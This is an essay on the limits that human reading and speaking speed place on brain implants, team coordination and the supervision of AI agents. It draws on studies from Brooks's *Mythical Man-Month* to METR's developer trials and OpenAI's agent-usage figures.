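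People read at about 20 bits per second because making sense of words is slow. The optic nerve can already carry far more than that. An implant that simply sent in more signals would not speed up reading, because the reader would still have to make sense of text that arrived through electrodes. Uploading knowledge in Musk's sense would mean changing the connections between neurons so that a person remembered something they had never learned. Those connections differ from one brain to the next, so a pattern copied from an expert would not mean the same thing in a beginner's brain.

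Jiang makes a similar argument about physical skills. A pianist's brain activity fits that pianist's hands, muscles and sense of touch. Someone who received a copy of it would still have to adapt it to their own body by playing, hearing the mistakes and correcting them. Stimulation might speed up this practice. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write facts or abstract ideas directly into the brain.

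The closest experiment so far strengthened memories that people were already forming. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues used electrodes to record patterns of activity in the hippocampus, a brain region essential for memory, while epilepsy patients successfully memorised images. The patients still had to look at the images, but playing similar patterns back through the electrodes improved their recall by about a third.

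Attempts to restore sight show that adding signals is difficult even when the goal is only to replace a lost sense. Several companies implanted electrodes in the eyes of blind people and stimulated the surviving nerve cells with signals from a camera. Zheng and Meister report that all the patients remained legally blind and that the main companies have closed. They suggest having a computer describe the scene in words instead, since people use only a few bits per second of what they see. A spoken description would help someone find a chair but would be a poor substitute for seeing a face.

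Touch has worked better. In 2021 Sharlene Flesher and colleagues gave a paralysed man a robotic arm that stimulated his brain when its fingers touched something. His median time to pick up and move an object fell from about 21 seconds to 10.

### What paralysed people gain

For a paralysed person, the body really is the bottleneck. Noland Arbaugh, who lost the use of his arms and legs in a 2016 accident, used to work a computer by tapping the screen with a stick in his mouth. In January 2024 he became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, which let him move a cursor with his thoughts. Vance writes in *The Merge* that Arbaugh had felt he only used up his family's resources and gave nothing back.

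The man with ALS used his implant on 444 of 653 days, at first only when a researcher was there. Once his carers could set it up themselves, which took about 20 minutes, he averaged nine and a half hours a day. He talked with his family and friends, sent emails and kept a full-time job.

Zheng and Meister point out that most paralysed people can still speak, and could tell a computer or a robot what to do without surgery. Voice commands work well for asking a robot for a drink, but are less convenient for drawing or playing a video game, which involve many small corrections that are hard to put into words. They also don't help people who have lost their voice.

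### What would refute the ceiling

The clearest evidence against a ceiling near the speed of speech would be a healthy person who chose the content freely and steadily communicated faster through an interface than by talking. For example, someone who speaks at 160 words a minute might produce their own sentences at 480 words a minute for an hour, and later confirm that the sentences said what they meant. If the sentences were as hard to predict as the person's speech, the rate would be about 40 bits per second. The ten-bit survey includes rates this high, but they came from other tasks or from a more generous way of counting.

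The user would have to choose the content freely, because a person copying text or repeating an auctioneer's stock phrases has little to decide. Researchers would also need to separate the user's choices from the language model's. They could give a second model everything the first one had suggested, and count only the information in what the user then accepted, changed or added.

Such a test on healthy volunteers is some way off, because non-invasive devices are too slow and few surgeons would operate on a healthy brain for the sake of speed. Musk said that Neuralink might consider implants for healthy people once thousands of patients had used them for years with minimal risk. He also plans to let paralysed users communicate faster than other people, so a paralysed user may be the first to test the limit.

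## Organisations and the cost of coordination

An organisation gets more done by adding people rather than by making each person faster, as an implant might. A thousand employees can make a thousand choices at once, and together they can build an airliner that none of them could build alone. But people whose work has to fit together need to tell each other what they are doing. They do this mostly by speaking and reading, at tens of bits per second, and the time it takes can cancel the benefit of having more people.

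### Why OS/360 ran late

In the 1960s IBM wrote OS/360, an operating system (the software that runs a computer's other programs) for a new line of computers. Frederick Brooks, who managed the project during its design, estimates in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that it took 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966, with more than 1,000 people working on it at the peak. The system was late, needed more memory than planned and cost several times the original estimate.

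Brooks blames part of the trouble on planning in person-months, as if 12 people could do in one month what one person does in 12. That works only when people can divide a task without having to communicate, as in reaping wheat. At the other extreme are tasks that can't be divided at all, such as pregnancy, which takes nine months. Debugging is often similar, because programmers may have to fix one fault before they can find the next. Most other programming can be divided, but the parts have to fit together.

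Brooks gives an example in which three programmers have four months for a job, and the first quarter of it takes two months instead of one. Nine person-months of work remain, with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them while the other two keep working, which leaves seven person-months. The team of five could do that in 1.4 months, finishing 4.4 months after the start, compared with five months if the manager had added nobody.

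However, the team also has to divide the work five ways instead of three, lose some of what it has done and test the system for longer. Brooks judges that the project would be just as late as if no one had been added. That would require these tasks and the lost work to take up three person-months, a figure he doesn't derive. He admits to "oversimplifying outrageously" when he states Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

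Too many people can also harm a project from the start. One of Brooks's managers wanted ten people to write the specifications for OS/360 in ten months, which was three months longer than the schedule allowed. Another offered to do it on time with 150 programmers who would otherwise have been idle. Brooks chose the 150, but they also finished three months late, and he estimates that their inconsistent design added a year to debugging. Nobody can know how the ten would have done, but Brooks concluded that a design should come from one person or a few people who agree.

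### Counting the links

If each of n people may need to talk to each of the others, the number of possible links is

n(n − 1)/2

A team of ten people has 45 possible links between pairs of members, and a team of 50 has 1,225, so a team five times as large has about 27 times as many links. Suppose everyone works 40 hours a week and spends half an hour of that time talking to each colleague.

| People | Possible links | Hours each person spends talking | Hours left for other work, whole team |
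|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 4.5 | 355 |
| 20 | 190 | 9.5 | 610 |
| 40 | 780 | 19.5 | 820 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 24.5 | 775 |
| 80 | 3,160 | 39.5 | 40 |

The team gets the most done with about 40 people, who together do as much as 20 could if they never had to talk. If people could tell each other the same things in a quarter of an hour, the best size would be about 80. The speed of speech therefore affects how large such a team can usefully be. Few real teams need every pair of members to talk, so the formula gives an upper limit on the time spent coordinating.

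Writing can replace many conversations, because one document can reach everyone. Each OS/360 programmer had a copy of a workbook containing all the project's documents. Within six months it was five feet thick, and about 150 pages changed every day. At 300 words a page, reading them in full would have taken more than three hours a day. The project marked the altered lines and circulated summaries, but filing the new pages still took up a significant part of each day. Shared files help AI agents too. In *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), coordination grew nearly with the square of team size without shared files, but roughly in proportion to team size with them.

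### Hierarchies and modules

In a strict hierarchy, where everyone talks only to their boss and their subordinates, 50 people need 49 links. Five teams of ten need 235 if everyone talks to everyone else on their team and the five leaders also talk to each other.

Brooks favours a plan by the programmer Harlan Mills that organises programmers like a surgical team. One person designs and writes the program, a deputy checks the ideas, and others edit the documents, build tools or run tests. A project of 200 people would then have 20 designers to coordinate, with 190 possible links between them instead of 19,900 among all 200 people. Brooks reports that the one small trial of the plan went extremely well, which is encouraging but weak evidence that it would work on a project of 200 people.

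A module is a part that people can use without knowing how it works inside. Brooks mentions a clock, which a child can learn to read without knowing what drives the hands. The computer scientist David Parnas proposed designing software as modules, and argued that programmers work best when they cannot see inside each other's modules. In 1975 Brooks called relying on perfectly defined interfaces "a recipe for disaster", but twenty years later he wrote that Parnas had been right.

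His original worry was reasonable. In one of his examples, a programmer lets a function run more slowly because other programs rarely use it, while a colleague is designing a major part of the system that depends on the function's speed. If the agreed description covers only what the function does, neither will notice the conflict until someone tests the parts together.

A hierarchy reduces the number of links needed between people, but it can delay and distort messages. *Corporate Hierarchy* (Ewens and Giroud, 2025) uses the online CVs of seven million employees to estimate that US public companies have ten layers on average. If two people at the bottom of a ten-layer company shared no manager except the chief executive, a message between them would go nine steps up and nine down. If each step preserved 90% of the detail and took one day, 15% of the detail would arrive after 18 days.

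Most people would telephone a colleague directly instead of passing a message through the hierarchy. Brooks recommends these informal calls, because a tree-shaped hierarchy suits a company's lines of authority much better than its flow of information. Ewens and Giroud infer layers of hierarchy from how people move between jobs, so their ten layers may not match ten steps in a chain of command.

Layers also have benefits. In one theory that Ewens and Giroud describe, managers solve unusual problems, so most employees need to learn only the common ones. Companies with more layers were more profitable but had higher overheads. In another version of the paper, Ewens and Giroud report that flatter companies coped better with Covid-19. These are correlations, so other differences between the companies may explain them.

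### Lost coordination and lost effort

Groups can also achieve less than expected because their members don't try as hard. The French agricultural engineer Maximilien Ringelmann had men pull on a rope and published the results in 1913. Men pulling alone averaged about 85 kilograms of force, compared with about 65 each in groups of seven and about 61 each in groups of 14. In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner used the term "process loss" for the gap between a group's potential and actual output, which he attributed to poor coordination and lower motivation.

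Alan Ingham and colleagues separated the two causes in 1974. They blindfolded volunteers and had the people behind them only pretend to pull. The volunteers had nobody to coordinate with, so any decline had to come from reduced effort. Volunteers who thought they were in groups of three or more pulled at about 85% of their solo strength. In real groups of six, people managed about 78%, so lower effort explained most of the loss.

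Coordination mattered more in a 1979 experiment in which Bibb Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins asked people to shout. Groups of six made 36% of the noise their members could make individually. People who wrongly believed they were shouting with five others reached 74%, a drop that reflects reduced effort. Imperfect coordination, including sound waves that partly cancelled out, roughly halved the remaining noise (0.36 / 0.74 ≈ 0.49).

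These tasks don't require people to exchange ideas, but brainstorming does. Four people who brainstorm together typically produce about half as many ideas as four who work alone and pool their lists. In 1987 Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe put people in separate rooms and let them speak only when nobody else in their group was speaking. This rule reduced the number of ideas about as much as meeting in person did, which suggests that waiting for a turn was the main cause. In an hour-long meeting of ten people, each person has an average of six minutes to speak, enough for about 960 words at a narrator's pace.

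### Productivity in open-source teams

Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and often contribute to, provide much larger samples. In *Big Data = Big Insights?*, Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) studied 201 GitHub projects with more than 100,000 developers. Most GitHub projects are small, so the researchers included many large ones. They found that output per developer fell as teams grew, and traced this to changes in how developers worked together. *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019) summarises an earlier study by Ingo Scholtes and colleagues, which found a similar decline in 58 projects. The decline was related to how much more often developers in larger teams edited each other's code.

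Other researchers have found the opposite. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes a study of projects with fewer than 20 contributors, in which total output rose faster than team size, though the effect was weaker above ten members. Both findings could be right if small teams gain more from working together than they lose to coordination.

The decline in large teams may also be partly due to how researchers count members. Gote and colleagues counted everyone who had contributed in the previous 42 weeks as a member, so someone who corrected one error and left would lower the average output per member without slowing anybody down.

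Communication between people accounts for only part of the difficulty of large programs. Someone working alone still has to remember how the parts fit together, and Brooks cites data in which individual programmers took more than four times as long to write a program twice as large.

### Are some groups more intelligent?

In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues proposed that groups have a general intelligence much as individuals do. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks that included puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor explained about 43% of the differences in performance. This factor was only weakly related to the members' own intelligence. Groups scored higher if members were good at reading emotions, took turns more evenly or included more women.

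Critics have challenged both claims. In 2017 Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran three similar studies in which the members' IQs explained about 80% of the differences between groups. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data the same year and found little support for a single factor. In 2021 Christoph Riedl and colleagues, including Woolley, combined 22 studies covering 1,356 groups. They found a general factor, and the way a group worked together predicted it better than the members' individual skills did. The size of any such factor remains uncertain, and a group that scores higher than other groups may still do no better than its best member working alone.

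### Larger teams and longer training in science

In 2019 Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects, and found that large teams tend to develop existing ideas while small ones more often disrupt them. They measured disruption from later citations:

D = (a − b)/(a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of the works it cites, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only those works. If a is 60 and b and c are both 20, then D is 0.4. A high score suggests the paper replaced its predecessors as a starting point.

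Most of the effect remained when the same people moved between small and large teams, so it isn't mainly due to different kinds of scientist joining them. But Alexander Petersen and colleagues have since argued that longer reference lists distort the score, and that correcting for this changes its relation with team size. Developing existing ideas can also be very valuable. About a thousand people wrote the paper on the first detection of gravitational waves, which confirmed a century-old prediction.

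Teams may be getting larger partly because each person can learn only a limited share of what is known. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge. In a 2009 study of American patents, he found that the age at which inventors received their first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade. Teams grew by about 17% per decade, and inventors became less likely to switch fields. Teamwork and specialisation were also more common in fields with more prior knowledge to learn, as his explanation predicts. However, longer schooling could have other causes, such as competition for jobs.

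Reading speed makes such a burden plausible. Someone who read at 238 words a minute for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would cover about 3,600 papers of 8,000 words each year, while scientists publish millions. Textbooks and better notation reduce how much each newcomer has to read, so the burden doesn't grow as fast as the literature.

AI may help individual researchers more than their fields. The review *AI and jobs* (2025) describes an analysis of 67.9 million papers in which scientists who used AI published 67% more than others. But research that used AI covered a range of topics that was about 5% narrower. Productive scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, so AI may not have caused all of the difference in output.

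### Using knowledge without taking it in

People benefit every day from knowledge they never learn. In 1776 Adam Smith described ten workers who divided up the job of making pins and produced 48,000 a day. He thought each of them might not have made 20 a day working alone. Nobody in such a workshop has to master the whole trade, and the buyer doesn't have to know anything about it.

Prices coordinate people in a similar way. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek used the example of tin becoming scarce. Its users see a higher price and use less, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. If the price could take any of a thousand equally likely values, it would carry about ten bits, while an account of the cause might fill a report. Ten bits can be enough because each buyer already knows how much they need tin and what they could use instead.

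This works only when a number contains what people need to know. Two programmers cannot learn from a price whether their modules will fit together, and a price may leave out harm to other people, such as pollution. Using markets also takes effort. In 1937 Ronald Coase argued that companies exist partly because it is often cheaper to direct an employee than to find a supplier and negotiate a contract for every task.

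Shared standards save effort by settling many questions once. Connecting each of 50 programs directly to all the others could require 1,225 agreements, but if they all follow one standard, each needs to be adapted only once. *The Headless Firm* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis for others to test, that standards could save effort in the same way when work is delegated to AI agents. The saving would disappear if the programs came to depend on details that the standard doesn't cover.

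Published science also lets one person's work serve many others. A doctor who trusts the people who reviewed a drug's trials can prescribe it without repeating the trials or even reading them. Prices, modules and publications all work because people receive a small result and don't need most of the detail behind it. Organisations and economies can therefore grow far beyond the 40 people in the earlier example without anyone reading faster.

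### AI tools inside organisations

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, distinguish competence, meaning how well workers do their own tasks, from coordination, meaning how well they work together. In their main example, output per worker is highest when the number of workers is

m = 1.75/(1 − y) − 1

where y measures coordination. If y is 0.75, the best size is six. Making everyone twice as competent leaves it at six, but raising y to 0.9 increases it to 16 or 17. The exact numbers depend on the formula they chose. The distinction is still useful, because AI that makes coordination cheaper should allow larger companies, while AI that does people's tasks may let small ones manage without hiring.

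So far there is more evidence of companies managing with fewer people. In *AI-Native Firms*, Kim and Koning (2026) found that American startups built around AI were 25% smaller than similar startups and had a share of managers about 15% lower, yet had comparable valuations. A company with 30 people instead of 40 has 44% fewer possible links between people, even if each conversation takes as long as before. Kim and Koning attribute much of the difference between the two groups to building AI into the product, so that software provides customers with what employees otherwise would have. Imas and colleagues also cite an experiment in which individuals with AI matched the quality of two-person teams without it.

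Evidence from established companies is weaker. Ewens and Giroud found fewer layers after companies adopted AI, but the result was significant only at the 10% level, and their data end in 2023, before AI agents were widely used. In a survey of 15,000 professionals reported by Fortune (2026), 41% said their companies had cut management layers the previous year. Companies also cut managers to save money, so the figure doesn't show that AI had taken over the managers' work.

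Ordinary software may have reduced the need for supervision too. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* found that after companies adopted shared tools for managing work, they hired fewer managers per worker and made decisions less centrally.

Studies of teams give mixed results. *When AI Joins the Team!* (2026) found that communication was less fragmented in software teams that had adopted AI, but found no significant difference in how often people coordinated. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), some pairs of employees had to meet, discuss a task and have an AI model draft a document from their conversation. Their documents scored lower than those of pairs without this procedure, but they were also shorter, and the AI grader tended to favour longer documents. Of the 62 pairs whose compliance the researchers could check, 23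 could not carry out the procedure at all. A badly chosen way of using AI can therefore increase the need for coordination, which it was meant to reduce.

Even a good tool may leave some coordination to people. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, models managers who spend part of their time with each worker on routine coordination and part on important decisions that need a person. Suppose each worker takes 10% of a manager's time, four fifths of it routine, so the manager can supervise ten people. An AI that handled all the routine coordination would raise the maximum to 50, because each worker would still need 2% of the manager's time. Amdahl's law limits speed-ups in the same way. Farach assumes that the remaining decisions exist and does not measure how much time they take.

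Liang considers several people who share a task while each directs AI agents. The people still have to keep their intentions consistent, and combining their results takes more effort as the agents produce more. If a newsroom's agents drafted ten times as many articles, for example, the editors would have many more to check against each other and would still have to agree on what the newspaper should say.

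## People directing AI agents

A person who gives work to an AI agent has to say what they want and then check whether they got it. Checking can take hours even when the request took seconds. The figure of ten bits per second describes how fast people can make requests, so it may be the wrong measure of how much work they can direct.

### Half a minute to ask, hours to check

Suppose a programmer writes a 60-word instruction for a new feature. At five characters a word and one bit per character, the instruction carries about 300 bits, which takes half a minute at ten bits per second. The agent returns 2,000 lines of code, or about 80,000 characters. The programmer would need 67 minutes to read them at 238 words a minute, the reading speed for ordinary prose.

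Code takes longer to read than prose. In 2006 Jason Cohen's company SmartBear, which sells code review tools, published a study of 2,500 reviews at the network-equipment maker Cisco. Reviewers found fewer faults when they went faster than about 500 lines an hour. At that pace, a programmer needs four hours to review a 2,000-line feature. If writing the feature by hand would have taken two eight-hour days, delegating it makes the programmer at most four times faster, however quickly the agent writes. A brain implant that sent the instruction to the agent instantly would save half a minute.

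The instruction can be short because the agent already has most of what it needs. The existing code shows how the project does things, and the model has learned what programmers usually want. A reviewer can't rely on that shared background, because they are looking for places where the agent misread it.

Suppose 400 details of the feature matter to the programmer, each could go one of two ways, and the agent gets 380 of them right. There are about 2¹¹⁰ ways to pick 20 details out of 400, so saying which ones are wrong takes about 110 bits, or eleven seconds at ten bits per second. If the programmer already knew where the mistakes were, they could correct the whole feature in less time than they took to ask for it, but they spend nearly all of the four hours finding them.

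Automated tests can find some of the faults in an agent's code, since they run in seconds and report only the failures. A proof checker can find more if someone has stated exactly what the program must do. But tests catch only the kinds of fault their writers thought of. In early 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, had maintainers of three open-source projects review code written by agents from 2024 and 2025. All of the code had passed a standard benchmark's automated tests, but the maintainers would have rejected about half of it.

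### A few well-chosen bits

An executive who picks one of eight equally likely plans supplies three bits of information, and thousands of people may then spend a year carrying out the plan. If agents can replace those people, a person's bit rate hardly limits how much work that person can direct. In that case, anyone who can state a goal should gain from better agents, and a short instruction should work nearly as well as a long one.

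But how much a person gains from this three-bit choice depends on how well they judge the plans. If the values of the eight plans follow a bell curve, someone who always recognises the best one will do 1.42 standard deviations better than the mean, on average. Someone whose ratings have a correlation of only 0.5 with the plans' true values can expect half that gain, or 0.71. To match the first person's expected gain, they would have to choose from about 270 plans, which at two minutes a plan would take nine hours of reading instead of 16 minutes.

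Executives also rarely see the full range of options, because their staff have already dropped most of them. Executives can choose only from the plans they see. When an agent draws up the shortlist, it makes many of the important choices.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out a less encouraging principle in his 1956 book *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. A controller can correct only as many kinds of disturbance as it can tell apart and answer. In bits, this law of requisite variety is

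H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) − H(response)

If the same response to two different disturbances always leads to two different outcomes, a supervisor's replies can remove no more bits of variation than they carry. For example, suppose an agent's work can go wrong in 16 equally likely ways, and its supervisor has four possible replies. The faults carry four bits and the replies at most two, so at least two bits of variation remain. The work can still end up in four or more states, only one of which the supervisor wanted. Learning 16 replies would not help a supervisor who could sort the faults into only four groups.

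The executive can choose a plan with three bits, but three bits are not enough to correct everything that might go wrong with it. Ashby's law predicts that people will lose control first where an agent can make many kinds of mistake that look alike to them. A lawyer may notice that a contract favours the wrong party but miss an error in a formula for interest, because a wrong formula looks much like a right one.

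The law's condition does not always hold. "Start again" can fix many kinds of fault, as long as the supervisor can see that something is wrong and the agent doesn't repeat the mistake. Ashby also accepted that a controller can get help from outside. A manager who appoints a good deputy makes one choice, and the deputy then deals with hundreds of disturbances. Automated tests can serve as the deputy, as can a second agent that reviews the first one's work. The person then has to judge how well the deputy works, which may be easier than judging all the work or may be just as hard.

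### Motivation, intelligence and knowledge

Other limits may take effect before sending instructions or reading results becomes a problem. In *Human Bottlenecks*, Borretti (2026) argues that people overestimate what AI will do for them, partly because they have no serious use for it. In Borretti's examples, most people who want an AI to write flashcards don't use flashcards, and those who imagine a perfect tutor would lose interest after one chapter.

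Borretti also lists limits within the person. Apps and calendars help people organise themselves, but only up to a point. An AI can't add much to someone's intelligence without doing all the thinking, which would leave the person with no role. Knowledge matters because people without it don't know what to ask and can't judge the answer: "If you don't have the knowledge, you don't understand the question." If this is right, a faster interface would change little, and intelligent, educated people would gain the most from the same agent.

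*Ingest: Human Bottlenecks*, a set of critical notes on the essay, objects that Borretti asserts these limits without testing them and that his thesis is hard to disprove. Parts of the thesis can be tested, though, including the part about motivation. Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente found in 2019 that about 3% of the people who joined free online courses from Harvard and MIT completed them. Many probably never meant to finish, but good, free teaching clearly did not give people the will to study.

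The evidence is mixed on whether people who know more gain more from AI. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave hundreds of small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser based on GPT-4. It made no difference to business performance on average, but owners whose businesses had been doing well did about 15% better, and those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found the opposite pattern among some 5,000 customer-support workers. An AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15% on average and by about 30% for novices, while the most experienced workers gained little.

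Customers told the support workers what was wrong, and the assistant had learned from the best staff's answers. But the Kenyan owners had to decide what to ask and which advice to follow. Borretti's prediction therefore seems more plausible for people who set their own tasks than for people who receive them.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. When developing a specific research question, the scientists typically supplied the idea themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. They followed up on the output after about a third of requests, for instance to have it checked or revised. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request called for more expertise. Either the AI made more mistakes on those requests or the scientists were better at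 noticing them, and in both cases the work needed someone who knew the subject. All three researchers work for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

### METR's trials with experienced developers

In early 2025, METR recruited 16 open-source developers to work on projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each one. They expected AI to reduce their completion time by 24%, but it increased it by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, they still believed AI had reduced it by 20%.

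The developers had plenty of knowledge and motivation, so Borretti's argument doesn't explain the result. Screen recordings showed that they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. They also spent time writing prompts and waiting. METR thought one likely cause was that much of what the developers knew about their projects had never been written down, so the tools lacked the context needed to follow short instructions. The developers misjudged their own speed, much as the volunteers wrongly thought amphetamine had improved their test scores. A person who can't tell whether a tool is helping will also find it hard to decide what to delegate.

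METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had been in the first trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 newcomers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

These figures probably understate the gain. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, so the trial lost many of the tasks where AI would have helped most. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR concluded that it had to change the trial's design. Agents have improved a great deal since then, and no trial of this kind has measured current ones.

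### Where a person's veto makes results worse

Supervising an AI makes sense if the supervisor's corrections improve the result. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, before agents were in wide use. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

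The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. In one experiment on classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations. In a test of spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. For every 100 reviews, then, people must have changed an average of four more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

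Combinations of people and AI did better at creating things, such as text or images, than at making decisions. But the average gain in creative tasks was not statistically significant, and only about a tenth of the results came from those tasks.

In newer experiments with doctors, the benefit of GPT-4 varied with the task. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with only their usual references scored 74%. The model alone scored about 92% with a prompt the researchers wrote. Typing and reading speed can't explain why the doctors gained so little. In a later experiment by the same group, 92 doctors decided how to manage a patient's care. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and about as high as the model alone.

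Working well with an AI may also be a separate skill from working well alone. In 2025, Christoph Riedl and Ben Weidmann compared how 667 people performed alone and with a chatbot. People who were better at taking another person's perspective performed better with the chatbot, but not alone. They may be quicker to see what missing information the chatbot needs.

When the AI is the better judge of a question, a person who approves or rejects each answer can lower the quality of the work. They can still be useful by deciding what the work is for.

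### Queues of unreviewed work

Checking becomes harder when many people send work to the same reviewer. If finished changes arrive at random, a reviewer needs s minutes for an average change, and reviews take up a fraction ρ of the reviewer's time, then a simple model of queues gives the average wait as

W = s × ρ/(1 − ρ)

If each review takes half an hour, a change waits 30 minutes for one when the reviewer is busy half the time, two hours at 80% and nine and a half hours at 95%. If agents produce changes faster than the reviewer can read them, the queue grows without limit. A team that seemed to be keeping up can therefore fall badly behind after a small rise in output.

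Long queues also create extra work. Armin Ronacher, who maintains open-source software, writes that many changes eventually become impossible to merge because the rest of the program has changed. By then, the person who submitted a change may no longer care about it. Ronacher hears people express excitement about the new speed of delivery and then, in private, confusion about how to keep up with it.

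In 2025, the analytics company Faros AI compared teams with more than 10,000 developers in total. Developers on teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more changes, but reviews took 91% longer. These are correlations, and Faros AI sells software for measuring developers' work. Feiyang Xu and colleagues found a related pattern in open-source projects after the arrival of GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code. Most of the increase in output came from less experienced contributors, while the core developers, who knew the projects best, reviewed 6.5% more code and wrote 19% less of their own.

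Ronacher compares this to the British textile industry during the industrial revolution. When inventors sped up one stage of production, the next stage couldn't keep up, so others worked on speeding up that one. Review may be sped up in the same way. Agents have already taken some work off busy experts at OpenAI, where teams held office hours to help researchers fix failing experiments. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that attendance fell during 2026 and that one team has stopped holding the sessions.

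### How many agents one person can supervise

Engineers studied this question for robots long before there were AI agents. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich used the term "fan-out" for the number of robots that one person can keep busy. If each can work for a time A by itself and then needs a person for a time I, the number is

N = (A + I)/I

If each agent works alone for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of a person's attention, one person can keep five agents busy. If the agents work twice as fast, each needs attention after ten minutes, and the person can keep only three busy. The person still gets through one result every five minutes, so faster agents add nothing once the person has no time left. They can direct more work only if each five minutes of attention covers a larger piece of work, or if each piece needs less than five minutes of attention.

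Real supervisors manage fewer machines than the formula allows, because several may need attention at once. In 2007 Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had people redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. People did about as well with 12 as with 8, but worse with 16. Performance also fell when they were busy more than about 70% of the time, which is roughly where waits in the queue formula start to rise steeply.

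Office workers may reach their limit sooner. In a Boston Consulting Group survey of about 1,500 American workers, published in early 2026, reported productivity was highest with two or three AI tools and lower with four or more. But the survey counted tools, which are not the same as agents, and people can badly misjudge their own productivity, as METR's developers did.

OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organisation in mid-August 2026. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so the ratio amounts to about 25 hours, or one agent per person running day and night. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the figure measures running time, not discoveries or successful experiments. OpenAI also found that more of its researchers were running four or more agents at once. That count includes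 agents started by other agents, so a researcher with a dozen running may be dealing directly with only one or two.

Reliable machines can be harder to supervise than unreliable ones. Open University Business School's *Flight Deck to Desktop* compares office workers who use AI to airline pilots. Automation saved pilots physical effort but made their work more mentally demanding, because they had to cross-check computers and recover from rare failures. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people fly a simulator while an automatic system monitored the engines and occasionally missed a fault. People caught 82% of the missed faults when the system's reliability kept changing, but only 33% when it stayed constant. When they had only the engines to monitor, they caught nearly all of them. A person supervising several dependable AI agents is in much the same position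 as the people who flew the simulator with a constantly reliable system.

### Inside OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Some of the heaviest users of agents work at AI companies. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without human help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success rates also varied by type of work, from 25% (code that serves models to users) to 79% (monitoring training runs).

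A simple model shows what such rates are worth. Say that a task would take a person time T, that checking the agent's attempt takes time c, and that the agent succeeds with probability p. If the person redoes every failure from scratch, the average time per task is

T′ = c + (1 − p)T

Delegation saves time only if p is greater than c/T. The table applies this to a three-hour task.

| Work | Share completed unaided | Speed-up with a 30-minute check | Speed-up with a 5-minute check |
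|---|---|---|---|
| Two-to-four-hour tasks, March | 23% | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Two-to-four-hour tasks, October | 46% | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Code that serves models | 25% | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| An agent that never fails | 100% | 6 | 36 |

Checking an agent's work faster helps a great deal when the agent usually succeeds, but little when it usually fails. As agents improve, checking therefore becomes a larger share of the remaining work. A person could skip the check if they knew the agent never failed, but they would need some way to learn that. The model overstates the effect of failures, since a person can often rescue an attempt with a hint. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

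Spending on AI agents has grown much faster than people's reading speed. OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 by the November report. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest users at up to $23,000 a day. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, $2,400 buys 240 million tokens. A person reading for eight hours without a break would get through about 150,000 of them, or one in 1,600. Most of those tokens are probably text that agents read rather than results, but researchers can still see only a tiny part of what their agents do.

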